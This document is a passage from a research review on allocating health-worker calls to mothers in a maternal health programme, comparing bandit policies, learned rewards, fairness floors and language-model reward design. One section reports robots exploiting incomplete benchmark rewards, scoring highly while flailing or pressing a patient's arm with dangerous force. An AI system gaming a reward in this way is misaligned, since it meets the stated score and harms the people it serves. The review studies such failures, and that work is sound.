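Both rules give up the chance to call women when and where a call would do the most good. This could be a serious loss, since the bandit did much better than a rotation in the field trial described earlier. But many of the rotation's calls went to women who were still listening, so some of the bandit's advantage may come from skipping them, which a lottery among non-listeners would also do.

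The example of R and S can show how much benefit is lost by sharing calls and how much by timing them badly. R and S compete for one call a week, and the figures are long-run averages. The benefit kept is relative to the benefit of giving R every call, as the Whittle policy does.

| Rule | S's share of calls | Average number listening | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always call R | 0% | 1.08 | 100% |
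| Draw lots, with a 10% chance for S | 10% | 1.07 | 96% |
| Count S's listening three times as much | 38% | 1.05 | 92% |
| Draw lots, with a 38% chance for S | 38% | 1.00 | 81% |
| Call whoever is not listening, and toss a coin if neither or both are | 58% | 0.99 | 78% |
| Take turns | 50% | 0.99 | 77% |
| Toss a coin every week | 50% | 0.97 | 73% |

The third and fourth rules give S the same share of calls, but the third keeps 11 percentage points more of the benefit because it times the calls better. This is the best argument for adjusting rewards instead of drawing lots, and it applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the adjustment. The example has only two mothers, so the advantage could be quite different in size in the real programme.

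A floor would be a compromise between a lottery and the bandit. The next table shows how different floors would affect the 597 high-risk mothers.

| Weekly floor for each mother | Calls needed to fund it | Calls left to target | Minimum chance of a call in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | 59 | 18% |
| 5% | 30 | 41 | 40% |
| 10% | 60 | 11 | 65% |
| 11.9% | 71 | 0 | 72% |

A floor of 0.1% would leave nobody with a zero chance and would use less than one call a week. But a woman at the floor would have only a 1% chance of a call in ten weeks. So the number of women with no chance is a poor measure of fairness by itself, and the full spread of chances is much more informative.

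### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A further simulation could show how much learning contributed. It would use the same mothers, budget and selection rule throughout and compare five versions:

1. the hand-written reward as it was
2. the same reward with a floor of, say, 5% for each high-risk mother
3. a weekly lottery among high-risk mothers who are not listening
4. WHIRL as Jain and colleagues ran it
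5. WHIRL trained on records that give the reassigned calls to the high-risk mothers who respond best

For each version, the researchers would report every woman's chance of a call and the total listening among all mothers and among high-risk mothers.

The fifth version is the most revealing because it changes only who receives the reassigned calls, and keeps the learning, the separate rewards and the manager's directive. If hundreds of high-risk mothers again had little or no chance of a call, the evenness in the original result must have come mainly from the random reassignment. That outcome seems likely because WHIRL is designed to reproduce whatever pattern is in its records.

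The second and third versions test whether learning is necessary for this goal. If either one spread calls as evenly as WHIRL and produced as much listening, a planner would have little reason to choose WHIRL, which is more complicated. If WHIRL produced clearly more listening for the same spread, it would have an advantage, probably from better timing. Jain and colleagues have published their code, so a team with access to ARMMAN's data could run all five fairly easily.

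### Choosing the constraint and its level

Supporters of learned rewards reasonably reply that a hand-written constraint may be as arbitrary as a hand-written reward, because someone must still choose the constraint and decide how strict to make it. A 2% floor and a 10% floor differ by 48 calls a week, and no one can tell from the listening data which is right.

Researchers who favour constraints partly agree. In the SoftFair paper, Li and Varakantham moved away from guaranteed minimums because the right number is hard to know in advance. But SoftFair has its own setting, c, which is harder to interpret. A health worker can probably say whether one call in ten weeks is a reasonable minimum, but she is unlikely to have an opinion on whether c should be 2 or 10.

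Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, propose an algorithm that learns a range of policies, each with a different balance between performance and several kinds of fairness. The people responsible see these options before choosing one. In tests on simulated hiring and card fraud detection, the algorithm found fairer policies that performed only slightly worse, though the trade-offs were greater for fraud detection.

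The options still depend on which kinds of fairness someone asked for. In the hiring simulation, policies that treated men and women equally as groups often did worse at treating similar applicants alike. Cimpean and colleagues also had to choose how far back to look. They point out that fairness over a long period doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter periods within it, so equal treatment over two years could come too late for a pregnant woman.

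Supporters of learning could reasonably suggest inferring the floor from experts' corrections instead of asking for a number. That might work well and would combine the two approaches. But anyone can read a floor and check whether the programme has met it, which is hardly true of 4,254 learned rewards.

Constraints become harder to manage as the goals multiply. A 5% floor for the 597 high-risk mothers would take 30 of the 71 weekly calls. Adding a 3% floor for the other 1,530 women would take another 46, bringing the total to 76, more than the health workers can make.

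## Whether people can state many goals at once

Jain and colleagues want to learn the reward function partly because they saw no clear way to write one by hand that includes all of ARMMAN's goals. This may be difficult because of how people think about trade-offs, or because of the tools they have for expressing them. If better tools would solve the problem, the case for learned rewards is weaker.

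People can state several goals at once in two main ways. They can give each goal a numerical weight, or they can describe the goals in words and have a language model write the reward.

### Choosing weights

The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum:

reward = (weight 1 × goal 1) + (weight 2 × goal 2) + ...

The weights in a reward function determine how much of one goal to trade for another, and even specialists choose them badly. Most of the evidence for this comes from driving and simulated control tasks rather than allocation, so it doesn't show how well a health worker would choose weights for a call list.

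Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training cars to drive themselves. For nine of the reward functions, they could calculate the total for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.)

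A designer also has to get the sizes of the rewards right, not just their order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten would still average 4 per trip (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), more than the 0 for staying parked. Staying parked scores higher only if the car crashes on more than one trip in six. To set that limit at one trip in a million, a designer would need a crash penalty of about 10 million, which few people would guess.

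Knox and colleagues did the same kind of calculation for the published reward functions. They roughly estimated that, even under the strictest one, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

A weighted sum also gives a weight of zero to anything the designer leaves out, such as passenger comfort. SAHELI's 0/1 reward likewise leaves out a mother's risk. Goals can also overlap. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, so the designer may weight that damage more heavily than intended. Separate weights for low income and low education could similarly double-count disadvantage.

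Designers usually find their weights by trial and error. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the algorithm drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way can overfit to one algorithm and one set of test conditions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found evidence of this in a controlled study of experts designing rewards.

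The experts in that study also tended to rate each combination of situation and action separately. An algorithm maximises total reward over time, so ratings that each look sensible can together define the wrong goal. The repaired reward for high-risk mothers may have gone wrong in this way, because its value of 0.3 for a low-risk mother looks reasonable in either state alone.

### Feedback on the weights

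The designers in these older studies had little to tell them whether a set of weights was any good, short of training an algorithm and watching it. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a quicker check in 2025, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An expert looks at pairs of outcomes, such as two recorded drives, and says which is better. The coefficient measures how well the reward's totals reproduce those choices:

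coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. If a reward ranks 12 of 15 pairs the same way as the expert and three the opposite way, it scores 0.6. If it ranks nine the same way and three the opposite way, and ties the other three, it scores 0.45.

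In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for a simple simulated task. Seeing the coefficient raised their rate of picking a working reward by 41%. However, choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the harder task. They asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One researcher acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all the participants could see the total reward for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

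The researchers then trained algorithms on each participant's final reward. When participants had seen the coefficient, the spacecraft reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% when they had not. Those who saw it also reported a workload about 30% lower. The other group had the same totals, so the benefit came from summarising them in one number.

The study is too small to show how large the benefit is. The standard errors are 0.18 with the coefficient and 0.20 without it. The average without it is also 0.20, which for five people means that one person's reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If a second person's reward in that group had succeeded as often, the gap would have roughly halved.

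The coefficient saved little effort: participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore trained reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient, with no manual tuning. In three simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander, these models matched or beat models trained with the standard method. So the same expert comparisons can be used to train a reward model as well as to help a person write a reward function.

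ARMMAN's managers could make similar comparisons between pairs of simulated call histories, but the learned reward function would depend on which pairs they saw. If no pair differed in how many high-risk mothers were left without a call, a reward function that excluded most of these mothers could still match every choice the managers made.

### One situation at a time

A designer can also avoid weighing everything at once. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people set weights for one environment at a time, then used an algorithm to infer a single reward for all the environments.

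The inference treats each set of weights as a clue. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose weights that produce good behaviour in the environment at hand:

probability of the chosen weights ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour they produce)

β is how reliable the designer is. The algorithm multiplies these probabilities across environments to find which true rewards would best explain all the choices, and plans with the average of the plausible ones. Weights that happen to work in a single environment therefore do not have to work everywhere.

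In the two main studies, 30 people set weights for a navigation puzzle and 60 set them for a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Designing for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average than designing for all together, and participants found it much easier. It also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best possible result in new environments, by 69.8%.

The advantage of designing separately was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every environment contained all five, the advantage disappeared, because people still had to weigh all the features against one another.

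This limits what ARMMAN could gain by setting priorities separately for each region or language. Mothers within every region probably differ in income, education and whether they have their own phone or share one. Separate rewards would also leave open how to divide the callers between regions. Asking about two goals at a time might work better, for instance how much more a call matters for a mother with no phone of her own than for one with a low income.

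Ratner and colleagues also showed the participants the correct path and asked for weights that would produce it, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The studies therefore test how well people can express a goal they already have, whereas a health programme must also decide what its goals are.

### Goals in plain language

A planner who dislikes numbers could simply say what she wants. Behari and colleagues built the Decision-Language Model (DLM) to turn requests in ordinary language into rewards for restless bandits:

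1. The planner types a request, for example to favour older mothers.
2. A language model gets this request and a list of what the programme knows about each mother, and writes candidate rewards as short pieces of code.
3. A planning algorithm finds a policy for each candidate and simulates it.
4. The program works out what share of the listening comes from each age, education and income group.
5. The language model picks the candidate whose results best fit the request, and uses it as an example when it writes the next round.

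The researchers tested 16 requests in simulation with ARMMAN's data. For each request, they also wrote their own reward, which the language model never saw. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the researchers' reward scores 1, the DLM averaged 0.93 and the ordinary 0/1 reward averaged 0.57. Without steps 3 to 5, the language model's rewards averaged 0.87, so most of the improvement over the 0/1 reward came from the first draft.

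This shows that a language model can come close to rewards people have written. The researchers had to write those rewards down to run the test, so the result cannot show that the rewards express goals people find too hard to write.

A request in words also leaves the weights open. The researchers give these examples for the request to favour older mothers:

| Reward written by | Value of listening, oldest mothers | Value of listening, others | Ratio |
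|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| The language model, first draft | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| The language model, after seeing simulated results | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

All three reward functions favour the oldest mothers, but one weights their listening 21 times as heavily as anyone else's and another only 1.2 times as heavily. The request does not determine which ratio is right, so someone has to choose. Here the language model set the ratio, and its output did not show the planner that there was a choice to make.

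Sometimes the language model also has to infer which mothers the planner means. One request was to favour "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. The language model's first draft also favoured mothers who could not read or who took their calls in the evening. After receiving the simulated results, its example favoured only mothers who used a husband's phone and had registered through certain organisations. Behari and colleagues say that a person may need to step in when a request is this vague.

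Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar problem with a small language model they had trained to write rewards for the same programme. They asked it to favour both young and elderly mothers. It wrote a reward that gave every mother a base value of 1 for listening and added 3 for the right age, but also 2 for low education and 1 for low income. A middle-aged mother with little education and a low income would count for 4, the same as a young mother with neither disadvantage.

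The researchers had deliberately corrupted this model's training data, so the example probably overstates how often a current model would do this. A more cautious training method removed the bonus for low income but kept the one for education. Helping poorer mothers may be a good goal, but the planner had not asked for it. She would need to read the code to find out that the model had added it.

### What "and" means

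Even a precise request can have more than one meaning when it combines two goals. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, illustrate this with a request of the form "prioritise A and prioritise B", for which they write two rewards. Applied to low-income mothers and older mothers, these are

product: reward = listening × low income × older

sum: reward = listening × low income + listening × older

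Each term is 1 if it is true of the mother and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the terms favours only mothers who are in both groups. Adding them favours mothers in either group, and counts those in both twice.

An example with four invented mothers shows who gains. As before, w is how much a call would achieve, and the index is D × w.

| Mother | w | D, product | D, sum | Index, product | Index, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
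| Low-income and older | 0.15 | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Low-income only | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Older only | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is only one call to give, it goes to the mother in both groups under the product formula. Under the sum formula she ranks third, even though her listening counts double, because the two mothers ahead of her respond much better to a call. Both formulas give zero weight to the mother who is in neither group. A planner who wanted to rank that mother lower rather than exclude her could add a plain "listening" term, which would give her a D of 1 and raise everyone else's by 1.

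A planner who said "low-income and older mothers" might have meant either formula. The sum seems closer to the usual meaning of "prioritise A and prioritise B", but it does not guarantee that both groups benefit. If low-income mothers respond better to calls, they could receive nearly all of the calls.

### Choosing between candidate rewards

Verma and colleagues found that the DLM often handled such conflicts badly. Some of its rewards strongly favoured one of the two groups, and others were worse for both groups than a reward it had already generated. The DLM had simulated results for each group but relied on the language model for an overall assessment of them.

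Their alternative, the Social Choice Language Model (SCLM), separates writing reward functions from choosing among them. It borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to combine voters' preferences, and treats each goal as a voter and each reward function as a candidate.

The language model writes 20 candidate rewards, in five rounds of four. A scorer then gives each candidate a separate score for every goal. It simulates the candidate's call lists and measures how much better they do than the ordinary lists on a reward written for that goal alone. Finally, a fixed rule the user selected combines the scores and picks the winner.

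The rule can maximise the sum of the scores, their product or the lowest score. These correspond to alpha-fairness with α at 0, at 1 and without limit, applied to goals instead of people. In this invented example, each rule picks a different reward:

| Candidate | Score on goal 1 | Score on goal 2 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 |
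| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The product makes sense only when all the scores are positive, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive number.

Imperfect scores can still lead to a good choice. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score lies between a fraction a of its true value and 1/a times that value, choosing the top scorer loses at most a fraction 1 − a² of the best candidate's value. If a is 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

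The researchers tested the method in simulations with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They took the mothers' characteristics and their behaviour without calls from ARMMAN's records, but invented the effects of the calls because the real estimates were too uncertain. They gave the method twelve requests, each to prioritise two groups, such as mothers with low incomes and older mothers. The table shows how much listening changed in the two groups compared with listening under the ordinary 0/1 reward.

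| How the reward was chosen | Changes in the two groups, added together | Change in the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, first draft only | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| DLM | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| SCLM, sum of scores given by a language model | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| SCLM, sum of simulated scores | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| SCLM, product of simulated scores | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| SCLM, lowest simulated score | +11.5% | +2.1% |

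When a planner asked the DLM to help two groups, one of them typically ended up worse off than if she had asked for nothing. The SCLM avoided this when it used simulated scores. When a language model scored the candidates from 1 to 5 instead, the same rule did little better than the DLM. So most of the improvement seems to come from measuring each goal properly, and an explicit rule helps little without that.

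Surprisingly, maximising the lowest score protected the worse-off group no better than maximising the sum did. One reason may be that the researchers counted only the most extreme category as "low" or "high", such as the lowest of seven income brackets. When they counted the two or three most extreme categories, maximising the lowest score did protect the worse-off group better.

But when "low income" covered the three lowest brackets, the combined change was negative under all three rules, at −3.4% for the sum. If a planner meant those brackets, her request would have slightly harmed, on average, the people she wanted to help. Neither the language model nor the selection rule can determine which brackets she means, but she could easily specify them.

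### Side effects on other groups

With a fixed number of calls, helping one group usually means calling others less. When Verma and colleagues had the DLM favour low-income mothers, listening fell among highly educated mothers. The request had not mentioned education, but income and education are related. A planner looking only at income groups would not see the loss.

The researchers tried to prevent such effects in two ways. With the DLM, they added an instruction to the request not to change how listening was distributed across other characteristics. With the SCLM, they made this a separate goal with its own score. They measured the unintended shift by how much listening would have to move between categories, and how far, to restore the original distribution.

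| Method | Change in listening for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| DLM, asked only to prioritise | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| DLM, also asked to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| SCLM, scored only on priorities | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| SCLM, also scored on shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model for fairness eliminated the gain for the prioritised groups and barely reduced the shift. Explicitly scoring the shift cut it to about a third of the DLM's original level and produced a larger gain for the prioritised groups.

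The comparison somewhat favours the SCLM, because it chose rewards using the same measure of shift that the researchers used to judge them. The language model was also an early version of Google's Gemini Pro, far weaker than current models, which might well follow the longer instruction. The planner would still have to trust such a model's judgement, whereas she can see the SCLM's scores and check the rule.

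Adding a goal also raised the gain for the prioritised groups from 13.1% to 15.4%, which is odd. If the scores had measured the priorities exactly and the candidates had been the same, a second goal could not have increased this gain. The increase probably reflects error in the scores or chance differences between runs.

Total listening is another thing that a request can damage without mentioning it. In the same simulations, the SCLM reduced it by 5.4% when it considered only the priorities:

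| Goals that the SCLM scored | Change for prioritised groups | Change in total listening |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | +13.1% | −5.4% |
| Priorities and total listening | +8.9% | −3.9% |
| Priorities, total listening and shifts | +11.5% | −3.9% |

The problem stayed manageable with more goals in this case. With all three kinds of goal, the SCLM kept most of the gain for the prioritised groups and lost less total listening.

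The SCLM still weights the goals, though less visibly. Before adding up the scores, it rescales those for shifts and total listening so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. How much a given change in total listening counts therefore depends on which other rewards the language model wrote. When the scores are added, a planner who splits one concern into three goals also counts it three times. Users can set the importance of each goal themselves, but then they have to choose weights again.

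Some shifts are also intended. A rule that kept the education groups exactly as they were would partly block ARMMAN's aim of moving calls to high-risk mothers, many of whom have little education. The simulation can only show which groups lose, so the planner has to decide which ones to protect.

All these measures also use group totals, so they would miss the exclusion of some mothers within a group. A planner could add a goal for this, such as the number of high-risk mothers with at least a 20% chance of a call in ten weeks. But the SCLM can pick only from reward functions the language model has written, and rewards based on age, income and education cannot reorder mothers who share those characteristics. To meet such a goal, the language model would need access to w when writing the reward, or the planner would need to add a floor.

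### High scores and unstated expectations

Language models have become much better at writing rewards since these tests. *BIRD*, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), compares methods that repeatedly write a reward, train an algorithm on it and revise the reward. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards for 21 simulated robot tasks. In one set of ten tasks, a robot arm did things like open windows and press buttons, and existing methods had already largely mastered six of them.

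The benchmark also shows that most of the complexity in these methods matters little. The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped. These were simple ones, such as summarising the feedback and keeping a record of the last few attempts. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two new methods, which ranked first and second overall.

Some robots that scored highly still behaved badly. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how well each robot had done its task and how natural its behaviour looked. In a set of humanoid robot tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed about instead. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more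 than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, both of them authors, and the tasks involve only robots. Still, the humanoid robots did so badly that other people would probably agree with the ratings.

The language model was only part of the problem. The benchmark's reward for walking, which came with the simulator, gave comparable scores to simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place. Its designers had left out things anyone would expect of walking. A stronger reward writer makes this problem worse if it finds better ways to raise an incomplete score.

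Staff in a call programme might assume, without saying so, that nobody will call the same woman ten weeks in a row, but this happened to mother R under the repaired reward. Evidence of a fault can also be missing. For instance, the force on the patient's arm is hard to see in a video.

### Help that makes many goals manageable

The studies suggest that people can state several goals at once but need help to turn them into a single reward. In both the Lunar Lander study and the SCLM tests, the help seems to have come from a measure of how well a reward served the stated goals. Planners could use such a measure without setting weights, by naming their goals, seeing how a few candidate rewards would affect each one, and choosing among the results.

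Allocation is well suited to this approach because the simulations are fast. On an ordinary computer, Verma and colleagues generated 360 candidate rewards for 2,100 mothers in about three hours. Most of the delay came from limits on access to the language model. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, training an algorithm after every change would have taken too long for people to wait.

For ARMMAN, a useful display would show four or five candidates side by side. For each, it would give the change in listening for each priority group, the change in total listening, the largest loss in any other group, and the number of high-risk mothers with little chance of a call. The last two figures matter most because a planner would be least likely to think to ask for them. The display would also need to define words like "low" and "older" with exact income brackets or age ranges.

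This weakens the argument that many goals require a learned reward. WHIRL's directives offer similar help, since a manager says which group should gain and then looks at a simulation. Both approaches could therefore use the same display. No study has compared them on the same goals or tested either with health workers. Relying on the display also means assuming that a manager who picks one candidate today would pick it again next week.

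## What expert decisions reveal about expert values

Learning a reward from an expert makes sense only if her decisions reflect her values. When a manager moves calls to one group of mothers, the algorithm treats the move as evidence of how much she values their listening. But she may be acting on a guess about who will respond, or on a prejudice, and she might choose differently next week.

### Values and expectations

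A health worker who never calls a particular mother may care less about her, or may expect the call to fail. In the formula index = D × w, caring less lowers D and expecting failure lowers w. The worker's call record reflects only the product, so we can't tell from it which factor is low.

Suppose a health worker who can make one call a week always calls mother R from the earlier examples, even in weeks when R is listening and S is not. R's w is 0.22 in those weeks, so S's index must be below 0.22 times R's D. S's implied value depends on how well the health worker expects S to respond.

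| Expected w for S when she is not listening | Most the health worker could value S's listening, relative to R's |
|---|---|
| 0 (a call would achieve nothing) | No limit |
| 0.14 (the figure used so far) | 1.6 times as much |
| 0.56 (the same as R) | 0.4 times as much |

With the usual figure of 0.14, she could value S's listening half as much again as R's and still never call her.

An algorithm that assumes the wrong w will infer the wrong D. This could easily happen at ARMMAN, where everyone in a cluster shares the same predicted response. If the model puts S in R's cluster, it gives her a w of 0.56. A health worker may know that S's husband takes the phone to work, and skip her for that reason. The algorithm would then infer that S's listening is worth at most 40% of R's. Even if S later got her own phone, the learned reward would still undervalue her listening.

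These predictions are based on little data. Jain and colleagues estimated them from ten weeks of listening, which gives at most nine week-to-week changes per woman, and most of the women never got a call.

Even the directive in the researchers' main example may mix values with expectations. They give two reasons for moving calls away from low-risk mothers: their listening matters less, and calls bring them little lift because they have other resources. If "lift" here means their response to a call, w already accounts for it, so lowering D as well would count it twice. A mother with half the response and half the reward has a quarter of the index.

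### Rewards that no record can separate

Ambiguity remains even when the algorithm knows exactly what the expert expects. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general result. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

The added terms cancel over time, apart from −Φ(starting state), which no decision can change. The old and new rewards therefore lead to the same decisions, so we can't tell them apart from data on those decisions, however much we collect.

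For example, suppose the old reward is 1 if a woman is listening this week, and Φ is 1 if she is listening and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.9, the new reward is 0 for listening this week and 0.9 for listening next week. An algorithm that stores a reward for each state and action would record this as 0.9 times her predicted chance of listening next week. When R is not listening, the stored reward is 0.54 with a call and 0.18 without one. If R stopped responding to calls, the stored reward would still be higher for calling her.

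WHIRL avoids this particular problem because its rewards depend only on a woman's state and not on whether she gets a call. Other methods can reduce the ambiguity by watching the expert under different conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that decisions under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve it. To save experts' time, the paper proposes letting the algorithm choose the conditions under which the expert demonstrates the task.

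A health programme could similarly ask a manager to imagine that R and S would respond equally well, so that her choice between them depends only on D. The question takes little effort to ask and would probably be more informative than weeks of call records, though she would have to set aside what she knows about the two women.

Ambiguous rewards can still be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences, learned from 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of IRL. But unlike drivers, who choose for themselves and soon find out whether a route was slow, a health worker chooses for other people and may never learn how a call would have affected a woman she skipped.

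### Inference without assumptions about rationality

All these methods assume that the expert pursues her goals fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an algorithm could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into decisions, including any biases. They proved that for every reward there is some planner that produces exactly the observed decisions.

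A health worker who always calls R might have any of these combinations:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| R's listening is valuable | Chooses what serves the goal |
| R's listening is harmful | Chooses what defeats the goal |
| Nothing matters | Calls R out of habit |

Watching her in more situations would not help, because any reward can be paired with a planner that reproduces whatever she does. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a short extra instruction, so the perverse explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one, and the habit explanation may be simpler than both. An algorithm given only the record of her decisions also cannot limit the damage by choosing cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward that fits the record makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

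Nobody seriously thinks that a health worker wants mothers to stop listening, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this knowledge comes from outside the record. They call such knowledge a *normative assumption* and suggest that people share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A manager's directive also supplies some of the missing knowledge, because in it she states which mothers she wants to favour.

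Smaller mistakes about how people decide are harder to rule out. WHIRL assumes that an expert ranks women by something like a Whittle index and makes random errors. If a health worker worked down an alphabetical list until her shift ended, WHIRL would give higher rewards to women near the top. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which mistakes of this kind common methods can tolerate. It concludes that completely eliminating ambiguity and mistaken assumptions will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

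### Inherited bias

If the inference works perfectly and the expert is prejudiced, the learned reward will encode that prejudice. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that using FairIRL with biased experts could perpetuate the experts' biases. Maruo and colleagues add that copying human allocations directly could make the bias worse.

The American hospital records described earlier show how this could happen. If an algorithm treated the lower spending on Black patients as the result of doctors' expert decisions, it might infer that doctors valued those patients' health less. But poor access to care explained part of the gap, so the algorithm could end up allocating care based on a prejudice that many doctors did not hold.

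People can also disagree about what counts as bias. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a donor kidney. Some would give lower priority to patients with a record of serious violent crime. Others would ignore criminal records, some because they thought the justice system's biases would carry over into medicine. One person worried about using obesity as a factor because it can reflect poverty.

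Three participants hoped that a computer would be more objective because they distrusted some of their own preferences, such as favouring patients with children because they were parents themselves. A system trained on their choices would learn the preferences they wanted it to correct.

A learned reward has an advantage over a copy of an expert's decisions if her prejudice lies in her expectations and not in her values. Suppose a manager wrongly believes that women who speak a certain language ignore calls. She values their listening at 1, like everyone else's, but expects a w of 0.14 when the true figure is 0.56, so her choices reflect an index of 0.14. Analysts who asked what she expected could recover the D of 1 and plan with the correct w, avoiding her mistake. But if they assumed that she knew the true w, they would infer a D of 0.25 and preserve her mistake as a value.

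When the prejudice is in D itself, only a judgement from outside the data can remove it, and a fairness constraint is one way to impose that judgement. Maruo and colleagues built the constraint into their network, and their tests suggest that this helps. A network from other researchers, designed to learn from examples with a penalty for unfairness, broke the fairness condition in nearly every test.

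An allocation can still be biased when it satisfies a constraint, as the earlier example of livers and patients under 45 showed. In one set of these tests, 15 people took turns choosing from five items, so ten got nothing. If the training examples had been prejudiced, the learned order could have put the same kind of people last every time.

### Judgements that change from day to day

A learned reward also assumes the expert would make roughly the same choices again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In most of the 60 questions in each session, people chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list,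 ability to work and obesity.

Every session repeated the same six pairs of patients, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 52 participants who had answered at least half the questions. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three hard pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

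These percentages overstate how consistent people are, because someone who answered at random would still score at least 50%. If a person departs from her usual choice 14% of the time, two of her answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The 24% figure is more relevant to a system that records one answer and applies it later.

Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because unusual answers took longer than usual ones. For one hard pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds against 9.1. People wavered most when their own apparent weights put the two patients close together. Switching between two patients may matter little to a person who sees them as nearly equal, but it matters to the patients. These close cases are also more useful to an algorithm than easy ones, because they show most precisely how much of one goal a person would trade for another.

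The researchers then trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |
| An artificial decision-maker with one fixed rule, different sessions | 88.6% |

People appear to agree with themselves only about six percentage points more often than with strangers, but the real difference is probably larger. Each model in the same-person comparison was fitted to one session, so it had more random error than the models used to compare different people, which were fitted to all of a person's sessions. Even the artificial decision-maker, which never changed its rule, reached only 88.6% agreement with itself, so more than half of the same-person disagreement could come from fitting models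 to so few answers. The rest suggests that people did change how they decided.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same among 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. The researchers compared the 147 people who were steadiest in both their answers and their apparent weights with the 153 who were least steady in both. Neural networks trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. For that group, errors also tended to grow as more questions separated the training data from the test.

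Some of this change may be legitimate. Over the sessions, the steadiest participants came to rely more on the factor they considered most important. They may have worked out what they really thought, in which case an algorithm should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone, and also need to ask people why their choices changed.

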